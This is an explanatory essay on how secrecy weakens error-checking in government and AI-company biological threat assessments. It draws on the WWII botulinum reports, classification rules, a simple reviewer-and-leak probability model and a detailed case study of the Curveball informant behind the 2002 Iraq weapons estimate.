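# Secrecy and the loss of error-checking in biological threat assessment

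## Secret threat assessments and the checks that open science relies on

A biological threat assessment is a judgment of who could carry out an attack with a disease-causing organism or a toxin, how they could do it, how likely the attack is, and how much harm it would do. Governments have long produced these assessments, and companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now do so too, because a capable system might help someone with the biology. Many of the findings are kept secret to avoid helping attackers, but this also keeps them from most of the people who could find mistakes in them.

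In an early case from the Second World War, Allied intelligence services regularly reported during preparations for the invasion of France that Germany might use botulinum toxin, the poison that causes botulism, as a weapon. Tatu and Feugeas (2021), in *Botulinum Toxin in WW2 German and Allied Armies*, drew on documents from the British National Archives and concluded that all of these reports were inaccurate. Germany had no such weapon, though some German scientists had tried to use the results of prewar French military research. According to *German Flooding of the Pontine Marshes in World War II*, Hitler had prohibited the development of biological weapons, but Scientific American's *The Nazis' Biowarfare Program at Dachau* describes research that went on at more than one institute despite the ban.

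The Allies committed resources in response to the reports. Scientists at Camp Detrick, the US Army's biological research center in Maryland, developed a vaccine. Before D-Day the Allies had over a million units, enough for about 300,000 troops, according to *Yesterday and Today* (2018), a review of the center's work. Doctors later used knowledge gained from this work, and a commander who cannot rule out a poison may be right to stock the vaccine. But a sensible precaution can rest on a wrong assessment, and in 1944 hardly anyone outside the secret services could dispute this one.

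### What an assessment contains

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), in its *DHS Risk Lexicon* (2010), separates the parts. Capability is an adversary's ability to attack with a particular method. Intent is the will to do so. An adversary with intent and no capability does not count as a threat in the department's usage, which requires both. From capability and intent together analysts estimate the likelihood that someone attempts an attack. Consequence is the effect of the attack, which analysts commonly measure in human, economic and psychological terms and by the damage to an organization's ability to do its job. Between the attempt and the harm stands vulnerability, the likelihood that an attempt succeeds. (DHS keeps "threat assessment" for the part about the adversary and calls the whole a "risk assessment"; in wider use the first term often covers both.)

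The simplest models multiply their components. Suppose, with invented figures, that analysts estimate a 10 percent chance of an attempt, a 20 percent chance that it succeeds, and 1,000 deaths if it does. The expected toll is 0.1 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 20 deaths. If the analysts have overstated any one of the three numbers tenfold, the result is ten times too high, and a reader can't tell from the result which number is wrong.

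The numbers for intent are much harder to check than those for capability, because capability tends to leave traces, such as buildings, equipment and trained staff, while intent may exist only in the minds of a few people. For attacks that have seldom or never happened, analysts fall back on what DHS calls subjective probability, a degree of belief based on the available evidence. The department gives the example of an estimated 10 percent chance of an attack within five years. Five years without an attack would not refute that estimate, which implies a 90 percent chance of no attack, and one attack would not prove it right. Judging whether the estimate was sound therefore requires looking at the reasoning behind it.

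### Who writes them and who reads them

Intelligence agencies write the best-known assessments. In the United States, their formal joint judgment on a question is called a National Intelligence Estimate. In a 2002 estimate, they wrongly concluded that Iraq had biological weapons. The agencies also publish a yearly survey of threats. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies, released the latest one and described intelligence for the president, the cabinet, policymakers and service members in *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (ODNI, 2026). Its director presented the assessment to the Senate's intelligence committee.

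The State Department reports each year on states that may be breaking arms control treaties, and its *2025 Arms Control Treaty Compliance Report* (2025) has separate biological entries for China, North Korea, Iran and Russia. The department prepares the report with the concurrence of the intelligence agencies and in consultation with the Departments of Defense and Energy and the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *New Language in the 2019 Report*, 2019). The report therefore gets a good deal of review, but all of it from inside the government. Congress receives an unclassified text, with classified annexes where necessary (Loftis, *Assessing the 2020 Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Compliance Report*, 2020), so an outside reader may see a finding without the evidence for it.

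Biodefense laboratories contribute technical findings about what an attacker could achieve. Most of their research is open. According to *Evaluating Classified Biodefense Research* (Aftergood, 2007), security specialist Gerald Epstein told a congressional subcommittee in 2007 that classified work made up less of American biodefense than many people suspected. He also said that the classified work at DHS would be among the most controversial parts of American biodefense.

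Risk modelers combine such findings with intelligence to produce numbers that officials use to set priorities. Their work can be too hard to check even when none of it is secret. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) judged many of the department's models weak, partly because undue complexity made them less transparent and harder to validate.

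AI companies have recently begun to assess biological threats as well. Their staff test whether a system could help a person cause biological harm, and managers use the results to decide whether to release it and what safeguards it needs. Some outside experts and government bodies may see the detailed results, but the public usually gets a summary.

### Classification, clearance and compartmentation

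A government classifies information by legally restricting it to people with official permission to see it. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets out the American rules. Officials may mark information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause, respectively, damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage to national security. They must be able to identify or describe that damage, and the information must fall within a listed category, such as intelligence sources and methods, the vulnerabilities of systems and infrastructure, or weapons of mass destruction. Officials may also classify a compilation of unclassified facts if the combination reveals something that the separate items do not, so a threat analysis assembled entirely from published papers can be secret.

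A clearance is official permission to see classified information up to a given level, but the holder must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a "need to know" the particular information. Compartmentation divides secrets further, so that even cleared people see only what their own task requires. For exceptionally sensitive matters, senior officials can set up "special access programs" with a small list of readers. The Information Security Oversight Office supervises the whole classification system, but an agency head may restrict knowledge of such a program within that office to its director and at most one colleague.

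The order has safeguards against abuse. Officials may not classify information to conceal error or prevent embarrassment. Authorized holders who think information is improperly classified are "encouraged and expected" to challenge its classification, and agencies must protect them from retribution. But these challenges concern the classification, not the accuracy of the information, so an analyst who agrees that a finding should be secret but thinks it is false needs another procedure to dispute it.

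The National Academies' *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* explains that the US government can classify only work done in its own laboratories or under its contracts, with narrow exceptions for nuclear weapons information and certain patent applications. A private AI company's biological findings therefore normally can't be classified, and the company protects them through employment contracts, nondisclosure agreements and trade-secret law. A government employee who leaks classified material risks prosecution as well as losing their clearance and job. A company employee who leaks findings usually risks dismissal or a lawsuit, although stealing trade secrets is also a federal crime.

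Rights of access differ even more. Anyone may request records from a federal agency under the Freedom of Information Act. The agency can withhold classified records only if they are "in fact properly classified" (the statute's words, reproduced in *Exemption 1* by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press), and the requester can contest that in court. Classification is also supposed to expire. Officials must set an end date, normally within 25 years, with exceptions for human sources and key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. The act gives nobody a right to a private company's files, and no general rule requires a company to open them after a set time. However, a company can show its evidence to any expert it chooses without waiting for a security clearance.

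### What an open scientific claim has to survive

According to a 1982 report on scientific secrecy that the National Academies quote, free communication allows new findings to be "subjected to the scrutiny of others and thereby verified or debunked". In practice, this scrutiny comes in several stages.

Peer review is criticism of work by qualified people who did not produce it. A journal's editor typically sends a manuscript to a few specialists, who look for faults in the design, analysis and conclusions. They seldom repeat the work, and they miss many errors. Published methods and data let any reader retrace the argument, and another group can replicate the study by repeating it to see whether it gets the same result. Critics can publish objections at any time, sometimes years later. If an objection is correct, the authors or the journal issue a correction, or retract the paper if its main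 finding no longer holds, and later readers can see the correction or retraction.

A calculation in the DHS lexicon shows why critics need to see the methods behind an estimate. Guards fail to stop an attack with probability 0.1 and security equipment fails with probability 0.3, so the attack succeeds with probability 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. This is correct only if the two failures are independent. If every event that defeats the guards also defeats the equipment, the true figure is 0.1, more than three times as high. A critic could raise this problem within minutes after seeing the calculation, but not after seeing only the result of "3 percent".

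Publishing only part of an assessment can leave the same problem. DHS suggests using relative figures to inform readers without disclosing sensitive information. In its example, three biological agents would cause 10,000, 7,000 and 3,000 deaths, and dividing each by the total gives shares of 0.5, 0.35 and 0.15. The shares preserve the ranking, but they would be the same if every death toll were ten times too high. Outsiders who see only the shares can therefore question the order of the agents but not the estimated number of deaths.

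Government and company secrecy weaken each check in somewhat different ways:

| Check | Classified government assessment | Confidential company finding |
|---|---|---|
| Peer review | Only cleared people with a need to know can take part | Only people whom the company admits can take part |
| Published methods and data | Largely absent; the public may get an unclassified summary | The company chooses how much to release |
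| Replication | Another team needs access to the same secrets | Outsiders can test a released system, but lack the private test material and any unreleased version |
| Criticism after publication | Critics have only the public text until declassification | Critics have only the public text, with no date for the rest |
| Correction and retraction | The agency can correct its judgment in secret, so people who relied on the public version may not hear of it | The company generally decides how to announce a change |

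The largest loss is probably in the middle rows. Peer review can continue privately, with cleared or invited reviewers, but whoever chooses them must guess what expertise would expose a mistake that nobody has yet noticed. After open publication, any reader can criticize the work, and a chemist, veterinarian or statistician with no connection to the project may happen to know a fact that reveals the error.

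Biology would struggle to make up this loss with cleared experts, because biologists have little experience working with security agencies. Nuclear weapons scientists, by contrast, have long worked as what the National Academies call a closed society. As a compromise between secrecy and openness, many cryptographers voluntarily show papers to the National Security Agency before publication, and they argue that a well-designed system should keep only its key secret and leave the algorithm open to attack by critics. The same arrangement would be harder to run in the life sciences, which publish far more papers. When the National Academies made the comparison, the leading cryptography journal published about 20 papers a year, while the journals of the American Society for Microbiology alone published 6,000.

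### The reasons for secrecy

There are still good reasons for secrecy. An intelligence finding can reveal who supplied it. If only four people attended a meeting, publishing an account of it may get one of them killed and will discourage other informants. A list of weaknesses in a country's defenses helps attackers as well as the officials who have to fix them, and the fixes can take years.

Scientific results can pose what biosecurity researchers call an information hazard, the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, gives the example of al-Qaeda's deputy leader, who started an anthrax program after studying Western biomedical publications. The program never produced the large-scale attack he wanted, so the case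 is stronger evidence that open literature can motivate someone to attempt an attack than that it can enable them to carry one out.

Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy, since a detailed account of a test may reveal to competitors how a system or its safeguards work. There is also a scientific reason to withhold test questions, because once public they can end up in the training data of later systems and make those systems' scores less meaningful.

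Epstein argued in 2007 that biology should keep its heavy presumption of openness, because disease kills millions of people and restricting knowledge also harms people, but that openness cannot be absolute because determined adversaries exist. Few people on either side would reject that, but deciding what to withhold is harder. Under RAND's framework, researchers score a project by the probability and impact of misuse, and high-risk work may go ahead with limits on publishing details "such as methods or data". Those are the details a critic needs most. The framework also provides for an independent review body, but that body weighs the risks and benefits of disclosure, not whether the finding is correct. An information hazard is by definition a hazard of true information, so anyone who withholds a finding on that ground assumes it is true without letting outside critics test it.

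### Threat analyses, red-team results and uplift findings

The withheld material is of several kinds, and they need different checks.

Threat analyses are judgments about what a particular adversary, whether a state or a group, has, wants and is likely to do. They rely on human sources and intercepted messages, so the main reason to withhold them is to protect those sources. No one can rerun them as an experiment. Reviewers can examine the evidence and the inferences, but they usually can't reach a firm verdict until they have ground truth, meaning later evidence good enough to show whether the assessment was right, such as an inspection, a defector's documents or an opened archive.

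A red team is a group asked to think or act as an adversary, or to attack a plan or conclusion, in order to expose its weaknesses. Its results are the most obviously useful to an attacker, at least until someone fixes the weakness. If the team gets past a safeguard, a second team with the same access can quickly confirm that it can be done. Failure is weaker evidence, because it shows only that these people did not succeed with the time and skill they had. To judge how reassuring a failure is, a reviewer needs to know who was on the team and what they tried, which short public summaries tend to omit.

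Uplift is the added ability that a person gains from an AI system compared with the help available without it. If, to invent figures again, 40 percent of participants complete a harmless stand-in task with the system and 25 percent complete it with ordinary internet searches, the uplift is 15 percentage points. The reliability of that figure depends largely on how many people took part, how skilled they were, what help the comparison group had, and how closely the stand-in resembles the dangerous work, none of which the figure itself shows. Errors can lead to either a false alarm or false reassurance. Of the three kinds of material, uplift findings are the closest to ordinary experimental science, and a second group could in principle repeat the study if the company gave it access to the tasks, the scoring rules and the same version of the system.

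## How secrecy lets errors survive

Secrecy affects an assessment mostly after it is finished, when other people would normally start looking for mistakes. In 1970 a Pentagon task force led by the physicist Frederick Seitz warned that classifying technical information could do more harm than good by "stifling critical discussion and review". The Moynihan Commission, which Congress created in the 1990s to study government secrecy, repeated the warning in its 1997 report. It put the direct cost of protecting classified information at more than $5.6 billion a year. Undetected mistakes are among the less tangible harms of secrecy, which the commission thought nearly impossible to quantify.

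### Fewer reviewers, and more alike

Most plainly, secrecy reduces the number of readers. The Open Source Center, a US intelligence unit that worked from publicly available material, once circulated a report on Bolivia's Muslims within the government but did not release it to the public. The report listed a Sunni association as Shia, a mistake that could have misled officials. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Secrecy and Error Correction in Open Source Intel*, the mistake came to light after the newsletter Secrecy News published the report without approval and a representative of the association wrote from La Paz to correct it. The report's subjects were best placed to find the error, but an agency would probably not have thought to ask them to review it.

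When agencies do pick reviewers, they choose from people who have clearances or can easily get them, and who tend to have similar training and employers. This pool is small for a field as broad as biology. In *Intelligence Support to the Life Science Community*, an article in the CIA's journal, Petro pointed out that tens of thousands of researchers around the world have the relevant expertise, and that their findings build on one another across seemingly unrelated fields.

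Reviewers with similar backgrounds may also share a mistaken assumption. In *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), Kathleen Vogel, a scholar of science and security, argues that American bioweapons analysts concentrate on materials, equipment and published science and neglect the social side of a weapons program: the practical skills people acquire only by working together, how managers organize them, and the politics around them. Vogel's case studies are the Soviet anthrax program, Iraq's supposed mobile laboratories and two projects in which scientists assembled viral genomes. More reviewers with the same technical outlook would not expose this omission, so Vogel wants analysts to combine technical data with social and political analysis.

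Petro expected discoveries in the life sciences to reduce the time, effort and expertise that a biological weapon requires, which is roughly the assumption Vogel questions. Petro was writing openly, so secrecy is not the only source of that assumption. Vogel's correction can also mislead, since an analyst who expects every program to struggle could underestimate a capable one. Secrecy makes such assumptions harder to correct, because a sociologist or historian of technology who doubts them seldom sees the assessments that rely on them.

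### Hidden sources and unrepeated work

Because agencies conceal their informants, someone reading three reports may be unable to tell whether they came from three people or one. This matters because intelligence officers rightly value confirmation. NATO's grading system gives its highest credibility mark to information that other independent sources confirm.

When sources are secret, readers can mistake repeated reports from one informant for independent evidence. Suppose a reader thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a report of this kind is twice as likely to appear if the claim is true. One report raises the odds to 2 to 1, a probability of 67 percent. Three independent reports raise them to 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1, or 89 percent. If all three repeat the same informant, the probability is still 67 percent, but a reader who can't see that may believe it is 89 percent. American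 analysts relied heavily on one informant they had not met, an Iraqi code-named Curveball, in the 2002 estimate of Iraq's biological weapons.

Hidden sources can also lead readers to reject true information. In May 1946 J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), sent a confidant of President Truman a letter about a Soviet spy ring in Washington. He described his source only as reliable. The letter listed some fourteen names, including Alger Hiss, but began with Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat whom hardly anyone could take for a spy. In *Chairman's Foreword*, Senator Moynihan, who chaired the commission, judged that the absurd names discredited the accurate ones. A reader with the evidence for each name could have told which were accurate.

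Secrecy also makes replication harder. Petro recounts a proposal from the early 1990s to divide sensitive biological research into compartments, so that scientists could exchange data only after establishing that their colleagues needed it to proceed with their own work. A scientist who wanted to repeat an experiment just because the result seemed odd would have trouble meeting that test, and one who had never heard of the result could not ask for the data. If a second laboratory in another compartment tries something similar and it doesn't work, the first may never find out, and its result can enter later assessments as established fact.

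### Owners who choose their critics, and outcomes that never arrive

People who control a secret document can avoid the criticism that a published paper is open to by not showing it to anyone likely to object. The Moynihan Commission observed that some officials welcome this insulation and extend secrecy beyond what the law authorizes. Senator John Kerry, who had reviewed thousands of classified documents about missing American servicemen, estimated that no more than a couple of hundred pages still deserved protection, and said that many of the rest hid political embarrassment. His estimate was an impression from reading the files, not the result of an audit.

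Withholding a secret from one's own side can preserve a mistake even when no one means to hide it. In the 1940s US Army codebreakers began to read Soviet messages about espionage in the United States, in a project called VENONA. The FBI received the results from 1948 and kept most of them in its director's vault, and the CIA did not learn of the project until 1952. Truman went on insisting that Republicans had trumped up the issue of disloyalty. The official historians whom Moynihan quotes found no definitive evidence that anyone had told the president about VENONA, though they allowed that he might have heard of it and missed its significance. The Soviet Union had known about the project since 1948 from an American cipher clerk, so by then the secrecy was doing more to preserve Truman's error than to deceive the Soviets.

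Even an honest and well-staffed agency needs to learn how its judgments turned out. In biology the outcome may never arrive, because attacks are so rare, or the response to the assessment may obscure it. The Allies stockpiled botulism vaccine in 1944 and no attack came, which was consistent both with Germany holding a weapon in reserve and with it having none. Even when the outcome is known, the original judgment may still be classified. The Moynihan Commission's *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* counted over 1.5 billion pages of government records more than 25 years old that remained classified. Outsiders can't compare a forecast with events if they can't read the forecast, so they can't tell which methods or offices tend to be wrong. Some researchers have scored analysts' forecasts from inside, but Just Security's *Does Pervasive Secrecy Impede Intelligence Collection?* found no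 discernible interest in the US intelligence agencies in studying how secrecy affects their own work.

### The extra weight of a secret

Readers may also trust a finding more because it is secret. Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014), in *The Secrecy Heuristic*, tested this in three experiments on American foreign policy. In the first, people gave secret information more weight than public information when making recommendations about foreign political candidates. In the second, people rated information from State Department and National Security Council documents as higher in quality when the experimenters presented the documents as secret. The third found the same effect for a National Security Council document, and people also thought better of others' decisions when these were based on secret information.

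For one experiment, according to The New York Times' *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?*, the researchers used two real policy papers from 1995, since released by the government, about stopping a sale of fighter jets between foreign countries. The text was the same whatever the label, so the content could not explain a difference in ratings. Rating secret information more highly has some basis, because it is sometimes better, as the blog Sources and Methods (2013) noted in its summary of the work. The experiments measured how highly people rated information, not whether they would miss an error in it. But a reader who starts with a higher opinion of a document has less reason to look for errors.

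National Intelligence University (2023), a publication of the US government's school for intelligence officers, describes a similar preference for classified information inside the agencies and says it sometimes reduces accuracy. Moynihan offered a possible example. In the spring of 1960 the social scientist Lloyd Free surveyed 1,000 Cubans and concluded that they were unlikely to abandon their "overwhelming allegiance" to Fidel Castro. The results were public. US agencies received them, and the Cuban embassy requested ten copies. A year later the United States backed the Bay of Pigs invasion, which its planners hoped would set off a popular revolt, but none occurred. Moynihan suspected that the survey would have had more influence if it had been classified. Nobody can test that, and planners had some reason to wonder how freely Cubans answered a pollster's questions, but the best evidence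 against the secret plan was publicly available.

### A model of reviewers, blind spots and leaks

A simple model combines several of these mechanisms. Suppose an assessment contains one error and *n* people review it independently, each with probability *p* of noticing it. The probability that they all miss it is (1−*p*)^*n*. With *p* = 0.1, the error survives 73 percent of the time with three reviewers and 0.5 percent of the time with fifty.

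The large group does so well because each reviewer has a separate chance, *p*, of catching the error. If all the reviewers share a mistaken assumption that hides the error, it survives no matter how many of them there are. When the probability of such a shared blind spot is *c*, the error gets past *n* reviewers with probability *c* + (1−*c*)(1−*p*)^*n*. With *c* = 0.3, fifty reviewers miss the error about 30 percent of the time, and a thousand would do hardly any better.

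More readers also mean more opportunities for a leak. If each of *n* readers independently discloses the secret with probability *q*, the chance of at least one leak is 1−(1−*q*)^*n*. The table uses *q* = 0.01.

| Reviewers | Error survives, no shared blind spot | Error survives, *c* = 0.3 | At least one leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 72.9% | 81.0% | 3.0% |
| 10 | 34.9% | 54.4% | 9.6% |
| 20 | 12.2% | 38.5% | 18.2% |
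| 50 | 0.5% | 30.4% | 39.5% |

Each new reviewer removes less of the remaining error than the one before. With these figures and *c* = 0.3, if an undetected error and a leak do equal harm, adding reviewers reduces the total expected harm up to the twenty-first. If the error does ten times as much harm as the leak, adding reviewers helps up to the forty-fifth. If the leak does ten times as much harm as the error, even the first reviewer adds more expected harm than they remove. It can therefore be right both to withhold a list of unrepaired weaknesses and to seek wide review of the case for a war.

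The choice of reviewers can matter more than their number. If fifty reviewers who may share a blind spot have already checked an assessment, adding another of the same kind lowers an error's chance of going unnoticed by less than 0.05 percentage points. Adding an outsider who doesn't share the blind spot, and who has the same 10 percent chance of noticing the error, lowers it by three points. Either reviewer adds the same risk of a leak.

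These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured *p*, *c* or *q* for secret biological assessments. In an experiment at the medical journal BMJ, Schroter and colleagues (2008) inserted nine major errors into test papers and found that reviewers caught about three on average. That would make *p* about 0.3 for faults visible on the page. Hidden sources and missing data would lower it further, so secrecy can reduce *p* as well as *n*.

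The model also gives every reviewer the same chance of spotting an error, although the Bolivian representative was almost certain to spot the one about the association and most other readers had no chance. It leaves out false objections, which can persuade authors to abandon a correct finding. And it counts an error as corrected once someone notices it. If authors act on only half of the valid objections, an error survives at least half the time, even when someone is certain to notice it.

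The Moynihan Commission believed that the government could protect its most important secrets better by keeping fewer of them. Its vice chairman, Combest, was less sure, and wrote in *Vice Chairman's Foreword* that protecting secrecy and reducing it were divergent goals that in some respects conflict. For a single document, the model supports Combest, since every added reader brings some risk. The commission was considering the whole system, and argued that officials who see too many trivial secrets stop taking the rules seriously, which raises *q* for the important ones too.

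The commissioners also objected that officials considered only the damage disclosure might do, the last of the table's three columns, when deciding whether to classify something. The commission proposed a law that would require officials to weigh the public benefit of disclosure as well, and would limit most classification to ten years unless an agency recertified the need. Congress did not pass it. President Obama's 2009 order set up a national declassification center, which the commission had also suggested. But in testimony to Congress that Unredacted published some 20 years after the report, a witness said that most of the recommendations "never happened".

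### What secrecy can do for accuracy

Secrecy can also help people find errors. Officials and analysts may speak more frankly when they don't expect their doubts to become public, and the Moynihan Commission accepted that governments need to protect internal deliberations, which often involve long periods of disagreement. Fear of exposure can also keep officials from making the record that a later reviewer would need. In 1996 Senate investigators looked into a presidential decision not to object to arms shipments to Bosnia and found that nobody had put it in writing. The deputy secretary of state explained that anything written down is more likely to come out.

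The need for frankness is a good reason to keep a discussion private, but a weaker reason to hide its result. Scientific journals commonly conceal reviewers' names so that a junior scientist can criticize a senior one, then publish the paper for anyone to criticize. Privacy also doesn't guarantee frankness, since the superior who decides on a participant's next promotion may be in the room.

A second defense of secrecy is that sharing an analysis gives away its value. In the Federation of American Scientists' *An Argument for Open Source Intelligence Secrecy*, the intelligence scholar Jennifer Sims argues that even insights drawn from public material can give a government a competitive edge, and that "edges disappear if you give them away". But an insight gives an edge only if it is correct, and by keeping it secret the government loses some of its means of checking whether it is.

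Open review has serious failings too. The Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, repeated 100 published studies and reported in 2015 that 36 percent of the replications gave a statistically significant result, compared with 97 percent of the originals. All of those papers had been open to criticism for years, but few people had checked them because journals and universities reward new findings far more than replications. Reviewers who share a popular theory also ask fewer questions of a paper that agrees with it, so its errors are more likely to survive. In the model's terms, publication raises the number of possible reviewers, but the number who actually check may stay close to zero and *c* may remain high.

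Outsiders also do badly when they lack the data. The historians of VENONA describe how Americans argued about Soviet espionage with little reliable information. Some suspected that spies remained at large, and others that the government was scapegoating the accused. A cleared reader of the decrypted messages could have corrected both camps. Three well-chosen reviewers with the full evidence may find an error that thousands of readers of a summary would miss. But someone who doubts a secret finding has to persuade its owners to share the evidence, while the psychologists who repeated the 100 studies needed no one's permission.

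## Iraq's biological weapons: the 2002 estimate

In a National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, the US intelligence agencies stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons and that most of its program was larger and more advanced than before the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had no such weapons. President Bush later appointed the WMD Commission, led by the judge Laurence Silberman and the former senator Charles Robb, to find out what had gone wrong. Its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) called the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all of their prewar judgments about Iraqi weapons.

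The main evidence for the judgment on biological weapons was a story about laboratories mounted on trucks, and nearly all of it came from Curveball. Several people with clearances had good reasons to doubt him well before the war. Investigators later read the secret files and interviewed most of those involved, so it is possible to trace the story from office to office and see where each doubt stopped being passed on.

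### One informant and a hundred reports

The agencies knew little about Iraq after UN weapons inspectors left in 1998. They had relied on the inspectors for information, and according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), they had no human source of their own inside the country reporting on its weapons programs. They also remembered underestimating Iraq's biological program before 1991. Early in 2000, an Iraqi chemical engineer seeking asylum in Germany seemed to provide the missing information. He told the German foreign intelligence service, the BND, that he had helped design seven mobile plants for making biological agents, and that one had started production in 1997.

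The BND questioned him and passed the results to the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), but would not let Americans meet him, saying that he refused to speak to them and knew no English. Interpreters translated his answers from English and Arabic into German, and DIA officers then translated them into English. Between January 2000 and September 2001 the DIA sent almost 100 of his reports to other agencies.

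The DIA officers did not try to check who he was. They told investigators that they were merely a "conduit" and that analysts should decide whether to believe him. But the analysts had only the reports. They could work out whether the equipment would function and whether a building stood where he said it did, but not whether he had ever worked on such a project. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq called the DIA's failure even to attempt validation a major one.

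Analysts at WINPAC, the CIA's center for weapons analysis, found his account detailed and technically plausible. Satellite images showed buildings at the sites he named but no mobile plants. The analysts counted the buildings as corroboration, although anyone who had visited the sites could have described them.

Warnings soon reached the CIA. In May 2000 a Defense Department employee on loan to the agency met Curveball to test his claim that he had been present at a biological accident that killed several coworkers. The medical results were inconclusive, but the employee noticed that Curveball spoke excellent English and had a bad hangover. No other American intelligence official met him before the war. Early in 2001 the Germans reported that he was "out of control" and that they could not find him. In April 2002 another foreign service that received his reports wrote that it was inclined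 to believe much of what he said, but some of his behavior was typical of fabricators.

CIA operations officers, who handle informants and deal with foreign services, shared these messages with WINPAC's analysts but not with analysts at other agencies. For example, a biological weapons analyst at the State Department could read Curveball's reports but did not know that the one American who had met him suspected him of having a drinking problem.

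The WINPAC analysts who did see the warnings still trusted him. In 2001 two foreign services had pointed out that satellite images of one site showed a wall across the path he said the trailers took. The analysts set this aside and speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive American satellites. By that reasoning, hardly any image could have counted against him. The CIA reasoned similarly about the 1990s inspections by the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), telling a senior official that "years of fruitless searches by UNSCOM indicate they are well hidden".

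### What readers of the estimate could see

In December 2000 the agencies wrote that reporting from "a single source" suggested that Iraq had produced biological agents, but that they could not confirm it. In the 2002 estimate they wrote that Iraq "has" biological weapons, and cited multiple sources for the mobile plants. Three of the four human sources had supplied only one report each.

| Source | Reports on mobile facilities | What happened to the reporting |
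|---|---|---|
| Curveball | About 100 | The CIA and DIA withdrew it as fabricated in 2004 |
| A second asylum seeker | 1 | He took back his claims in October 2003, but the DIA did not withdraw or correct the report |
| A defector linked to the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group | 1 | The DIA declared him a fabricator in May 2002 but left the report in circulation |
| A fourth source | 1 | The WMD Commission called the source problematic and published few details |

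An ordinary retraction system might have prevented the mistake in the third row. The DIA sent out a notice that the defector was a fabricator but did not attach it to his report. An analyst who later found the report had to remember the notice and recognize that both were about the same man. By July 2002 his claim was appearing in new assessments, and it went from there into the estimate.

In the estimate, the agencies described Curveball as "credible", by which they apparently meant only that his account was technically plausible. They did not tell readers that they had been unable to question him, or that the Germans found him hard to handle. The State Department's analyst later told the Senate Intelligence Committee that without Curveball, one could honestly say only that Iraq had a motive for a mobile program and was trying to buy components that would support one.

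Curveball's story also affected the judgment on chemical weapons. A senior analyst told the WMD Commission that he and his colleagues had been coming to believe that Iraq had little left of its chemical program. Curveball's reports reversed that shift, because the analysts reasoned that a country hiding biological production was probably hiding chemical production too. A reader who took the chemical finding as separate evidence that Iraq was rearming would therefore have counted Curveball's reports twice.

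The agencies normally take several months to write an estimate. At the Senate's request, they finished this one in about three weeks, and they held one long session to settle their differences. Officials were also preparing an unclassified paper on the same subject, and while making the two texts consistent they dropped caveats such as "we assess" from the key judgments. The commission concluded that the deadline had not substantially affected the judgments, because the analysts already believed them.

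### The doubts that did not reach Powell

Around the time the agencies were finishing the estimate, the head of the CIA division that dealt with the BND had lunch with a BND representative and asked for access to Curveball. By the division chief's account, the German replied that Curveball was "crazy" and might be a fabricator, and that the BND would deny this publicly to avoid embarrassment. The division chief told colleagues but thought it was "no big deal" because he assumed the agencies had plenty of other evidence.

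On December 19 an aide to John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, called a meeting to settle how far the agency trusted Curveball. One of the division's senior officers argued that nobody had properly vetted him, that his stories had improved over time, and that he had become less helpful after obtaining the right to stay in Germany. She also thought he could have taken some of his information from public sources. A WINPAC analyst replied that his reports were detailed, accurate and corroborated, and questioned whether the officer knew them well enough to judge. The aide deferred to the analyst and wrote a summary that played down the objections. The next day the Germans again refused access to Curveball, but allowed the United States to use the information publicly if it protected the source.

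In late January 2003 the CIA's station in Germany warned headquarters that nobody had been able to verify Curveball's information and urged serious thought before using it on so important a subject. Secretary of State Colin Powell was then preparing a speech to the UN Security Council and spent days at the CIA removing weak evidence from it. The division chief says that he crossed Curveball's material out of a draft, told McLaughlin that Curveball might be a fabricator, and raised the problem with the CIA's director, George Tenet, by phone the night before the speech. McLaughlin did not remember such a warning, and Tenet denied that he and the division chief had discussed Curveball.

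The WMD Commission took no sworn testimony and did not try to assign personal blame. It was confident that McLaughlin had heard doubts in some form, but found no evidence that anyone had passed them to Powell. It noticed that the criticism grew milder as it moved up the hierarchy and when officers wrote it down.

The Defense Department employee who had met Curveball made a last attempt to raise doubts on February 4. After reading a draft of the speech, he e-mailed a CIA official to ask whether Curveball was really who he claimed to be and should be the "backbone" of the case. *The Dots Never Existed*, a news story from July 2004, quotes the official's reply from the Senate report that the war would happen "regardless of what Curve Ball said or didn't say".

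Powell described the mobile laboratories to the Security Council the next day, using the same four sources as the estimate. A DIA official who knew about the fabrication notice had attended two of the preparatory meetings, but had not realized that some of the information came from the discredited defector.

Compartmentation kept some people from learning of Curveball's weaknesses and others from learning how much depended on him. The operations officers knew the weaknesses, but some of them learned of his importance only in early 2003. Most analysts outside the CIA could judge his importance from the reports but had not seen the warnings. Powell knew neither how weak the source was nor how important. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that the CIA protected its sources so closely that it kept information from analysts with a legitimate need for it. But WINPAC's analysts knew both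 his weaknesses and his importance and still believed him, so wider sharing would have helped only if it had reached someone more skeptical.

### The trailers and the search of Iraq

In April and May 2003, coalition forces in Iraq captured two trailers that resembled the plants Curveball had described. When officials showed him photographs, he identified parts similar to those in his reports. The CIA announced in May that the trailers were probably mobile biological weapons plants. It was relying on the original informant to interpret evidence meant to confirm his story.

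The DIA had also sent a technical team to examine the trailers. The Washington Post reported in 2006 that the team, nine American and British civilian experts, unanimously concluded that the trailers had nothing to do with biological weapons. They sent their findings to Washington on May 27, a day before the CIA and DIA published the opposite conclusion. Military specialists who had seen the trailers earlier had thought they were weapons laboratories, so officials had conflicting advice. But they published only one side and classified the technical team's 122-page final report as secret.

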